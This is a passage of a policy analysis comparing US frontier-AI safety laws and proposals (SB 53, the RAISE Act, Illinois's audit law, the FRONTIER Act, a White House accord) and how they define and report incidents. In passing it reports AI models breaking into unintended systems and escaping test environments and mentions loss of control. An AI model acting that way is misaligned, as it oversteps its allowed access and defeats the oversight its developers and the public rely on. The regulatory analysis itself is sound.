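After the veto, Newsom asked the academics Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to help lead work on rules he could support. The resulting Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published its final report in June 2025. Fitzgerald's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* says the report emphasised empirical research and a balance between AI's benefits and risks. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains that it also strongly emphasised transparency and reporting. In July, Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to include the report's findings. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

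SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes fake intimate images and biased hiring, however many people they harm.

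The law applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers must publish a basic report when they release such a model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. According to CalMatters, these larger developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects staff who tell regulators or their employer about a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

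SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown capability, compulsory tests, liability for harm and new board. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill further with late amendments that exempted publicly available information, let smaller developers file a less detailed report, and required some kinds of incident to be reported only if they actually cause harm.

Like SB 1047, the law Newsom signed concentrates on the biggest developers and does little about small models. But it is much lighter, which suggests that he cared more about the burden on companies than about the gap in coverage. Industry groups still objected. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told Fitzgerald that the bill was "untethered to measurable standards". That is partly fair, but nobody could have written good measurable standards without the kind of evidence the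 bill was meant to collect.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original bill covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing. It let the attorney general seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendments lowered the penalties and replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

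New York still requires incident reports sooner, within 72 hours of the developer determining that an incident has occurred. Its law is also more flexible, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules and adjust some requirements without a bill (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That office may also accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. If Congress passes adequate rules, New York could therefore avoid duplicating them even without federal preemption.

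Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This is the simpler kind of audit, which checks whether a company complied with its own standards, so a company with a vague plan could pass easily (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The law also requires better internal channels for whistleblowers. It takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

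Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Developers are unlikely to build separate models for other states, so Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress's main version, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), had not had a hearing by mid-September 2026. The text introduced in July uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 53 and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, but adds cyber weapons to the weapons clause. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

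Other duties depend on a company's size over the previous three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also have to publish a framework, commission a yearly audit, and send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether its precautions were adequate. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

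The bill contains sensible protections against auditors favouring the companies they audit. A company and its auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The verifier would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. A verifier could lose its licence if it approved a model whose precautions proved inadequate. But a company could restrict its auditors' note-taking, and verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

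The hardest part is the standard that verifiers would apply. They would accept a developer's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and that the catastrophe it might cause would do $2 trillion in damage. The model would pass only if the verifier put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. Forecasters disagree widely about such probabilities, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. The department would approve verifiers' methods in advance, which might narrow the gap, but officials would then be deciding a question that Congress had avoided.

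The evidence would also come slowly. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by late December. The largest developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier, who would have up to six months to report. Even if the department issued that licence in January 2028, the first report might not arrive until mid-2029.

The bill summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists no section protecting whistleblowers, though Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, has a separate bill on the subject. The public could report incidents confidentially, but officials would not be required to review those reports, as they would the companies' reports.

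Trahan's November revision would widen incident reporting and let states keep stricter laws. It would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors largely without people, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not released the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

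### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent board members receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. They should also make sure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways, which was plainly a response to the summer's incidents.

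Trump called the tech firms' accord to police their own AI development "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Elon Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than companies grading only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

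The accord could produce audits before 2028, when they start in Illinois. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so legislators may learn nothing from the audits.

| Measure | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audit | Can officials stop a model? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 15 days | None | No | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | 72 hours | None | No | January 2027 |
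| Illinois law | Set by the law | Yearly, against the company's own plan | No | January 2027; audits 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 72 hours | Yearly; licensed verifiers for the largest firms | Yes, in an emergency | Not passed |
| White House accord | None | Yes, standards unspecified | No | Voluntary, September 2026 |

Trump had already signed an order in June asking companies to give the government early access to new models. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the voluntary review, but the final order allowed 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The government did not publish the framework for these reviews, and on 9 September a coalition asked Trump to release it in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A secret review may help officials, but it does little to help a committee draft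 a bill.

### What counts as an incident

By early December 2026, SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force, so there could be no filings or enforcement under the New York and Illinois laws. Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised yearly summaries until January 2027. The public knows about incidents mostly from companies' own disclosures, such as those about the break-ins. OpenAI also announced on 28 September that it was holding back a model, Astra 6.1, because the model had failed the company's safety tests.

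SB 53 probably did not require companies to report the break-ins, because the late amendments count a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model but does not define the phrase, so a company could argue that a model that attacked the wrong network while following its instructions was still under control.

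A third definition, in the AI Kill Switch Act, would probably exclude the Hugging Face breach that prompted the bill. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" that involve systems offered to customers. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

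Near misses are the best evidence about a danger that has not yet killed anyone, so a reporting law that covers only incidents that cause injuries loses most of its value to legislators. Deadlines matter less, because a 72-hour limit that starts when a company learns of an incident does not require it to look for one. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until September.

### Disclosure without power to act

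None of the three state laws gives officials the power to stop a model after reading an alarming report. A company that publishes its plan, follows it and reports on time has complied, even if the report describes something dreadful. Customers, journalists and legislators could react, but a legislature would probably take months to act.

The FRONTIER Act partly fills this gap with emergency orders. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary. Drafts of a Senate bill by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz would instead make companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models do, according to a Politico report cited in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. SB 1047 was an earlier attempt at something similar.

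Adding such powers takes up legislators' attention. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside auditing, so legislation on those subjects could move quickly. The veto of SB 1047 suggests that a bill with stronger powers may not become law at all.

### Large firms and small models

Paperwork usually costs a small company more, relative to its income, than a large one. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the sponsors say the Act's tiers let "smaller innovators" avoid needless red tape. This seems right for most start-ups, which train models with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Informal arrangements may favour large firms more than published rules do. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports complaints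 about the unpublished federal framework, which companies can hardly prepare for if they cannot read it.

The tiers create a gap for unusual companies. A developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a higher tier, so a lab that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would not need a framework or an audit, and it would not have to publish a report until it released a model, even though the lab's internal use of the model could be the main danger.

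Newsom's objection about small models also remains. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount required halved every year, an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in two years, and models with that ability would no longer be above the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models again.

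A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger better than one based on computing, but a developer would have to test a model before knowing whether the law applied to it. Computing is easy to count before training starts. Legislatures could compromise by keeping the computing threshold for the full duties and requiring incident reports from every developer, whatever the size of its model. The reporting rule would put little burden on small firms unless something went wrong.

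### Whether reports make later laws cheaper

Reporting duties take up legislative time now, but supporters hope they will save some later. Legislatures have already reused earlier drafting. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, the Illinois law differs from both mainly in its audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act repeats SB 53's definitions almost word for word. State laws may also prompt Congress to act. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that the state laws were a reason for more optimism about a federal law.

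It is less clear that the reports will help. A committee that knew how often models had escaped their test environments could write a narrow rule about test networks instead of debating whether AI could end the world. But under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive only anonymised, combined figures, the first by 1 January 2028. If the bill passed on 1 July 2027, the department could take until 28 December to open its reporting channel, so the first report might cover only a few days. The bill also does not require companies to disclose the number of test runs or hours of use behind their incidents, though the department could ask for this by regulation. Without those figures, a rise in reports would be as ambiguous as a rise in an incident database's total.
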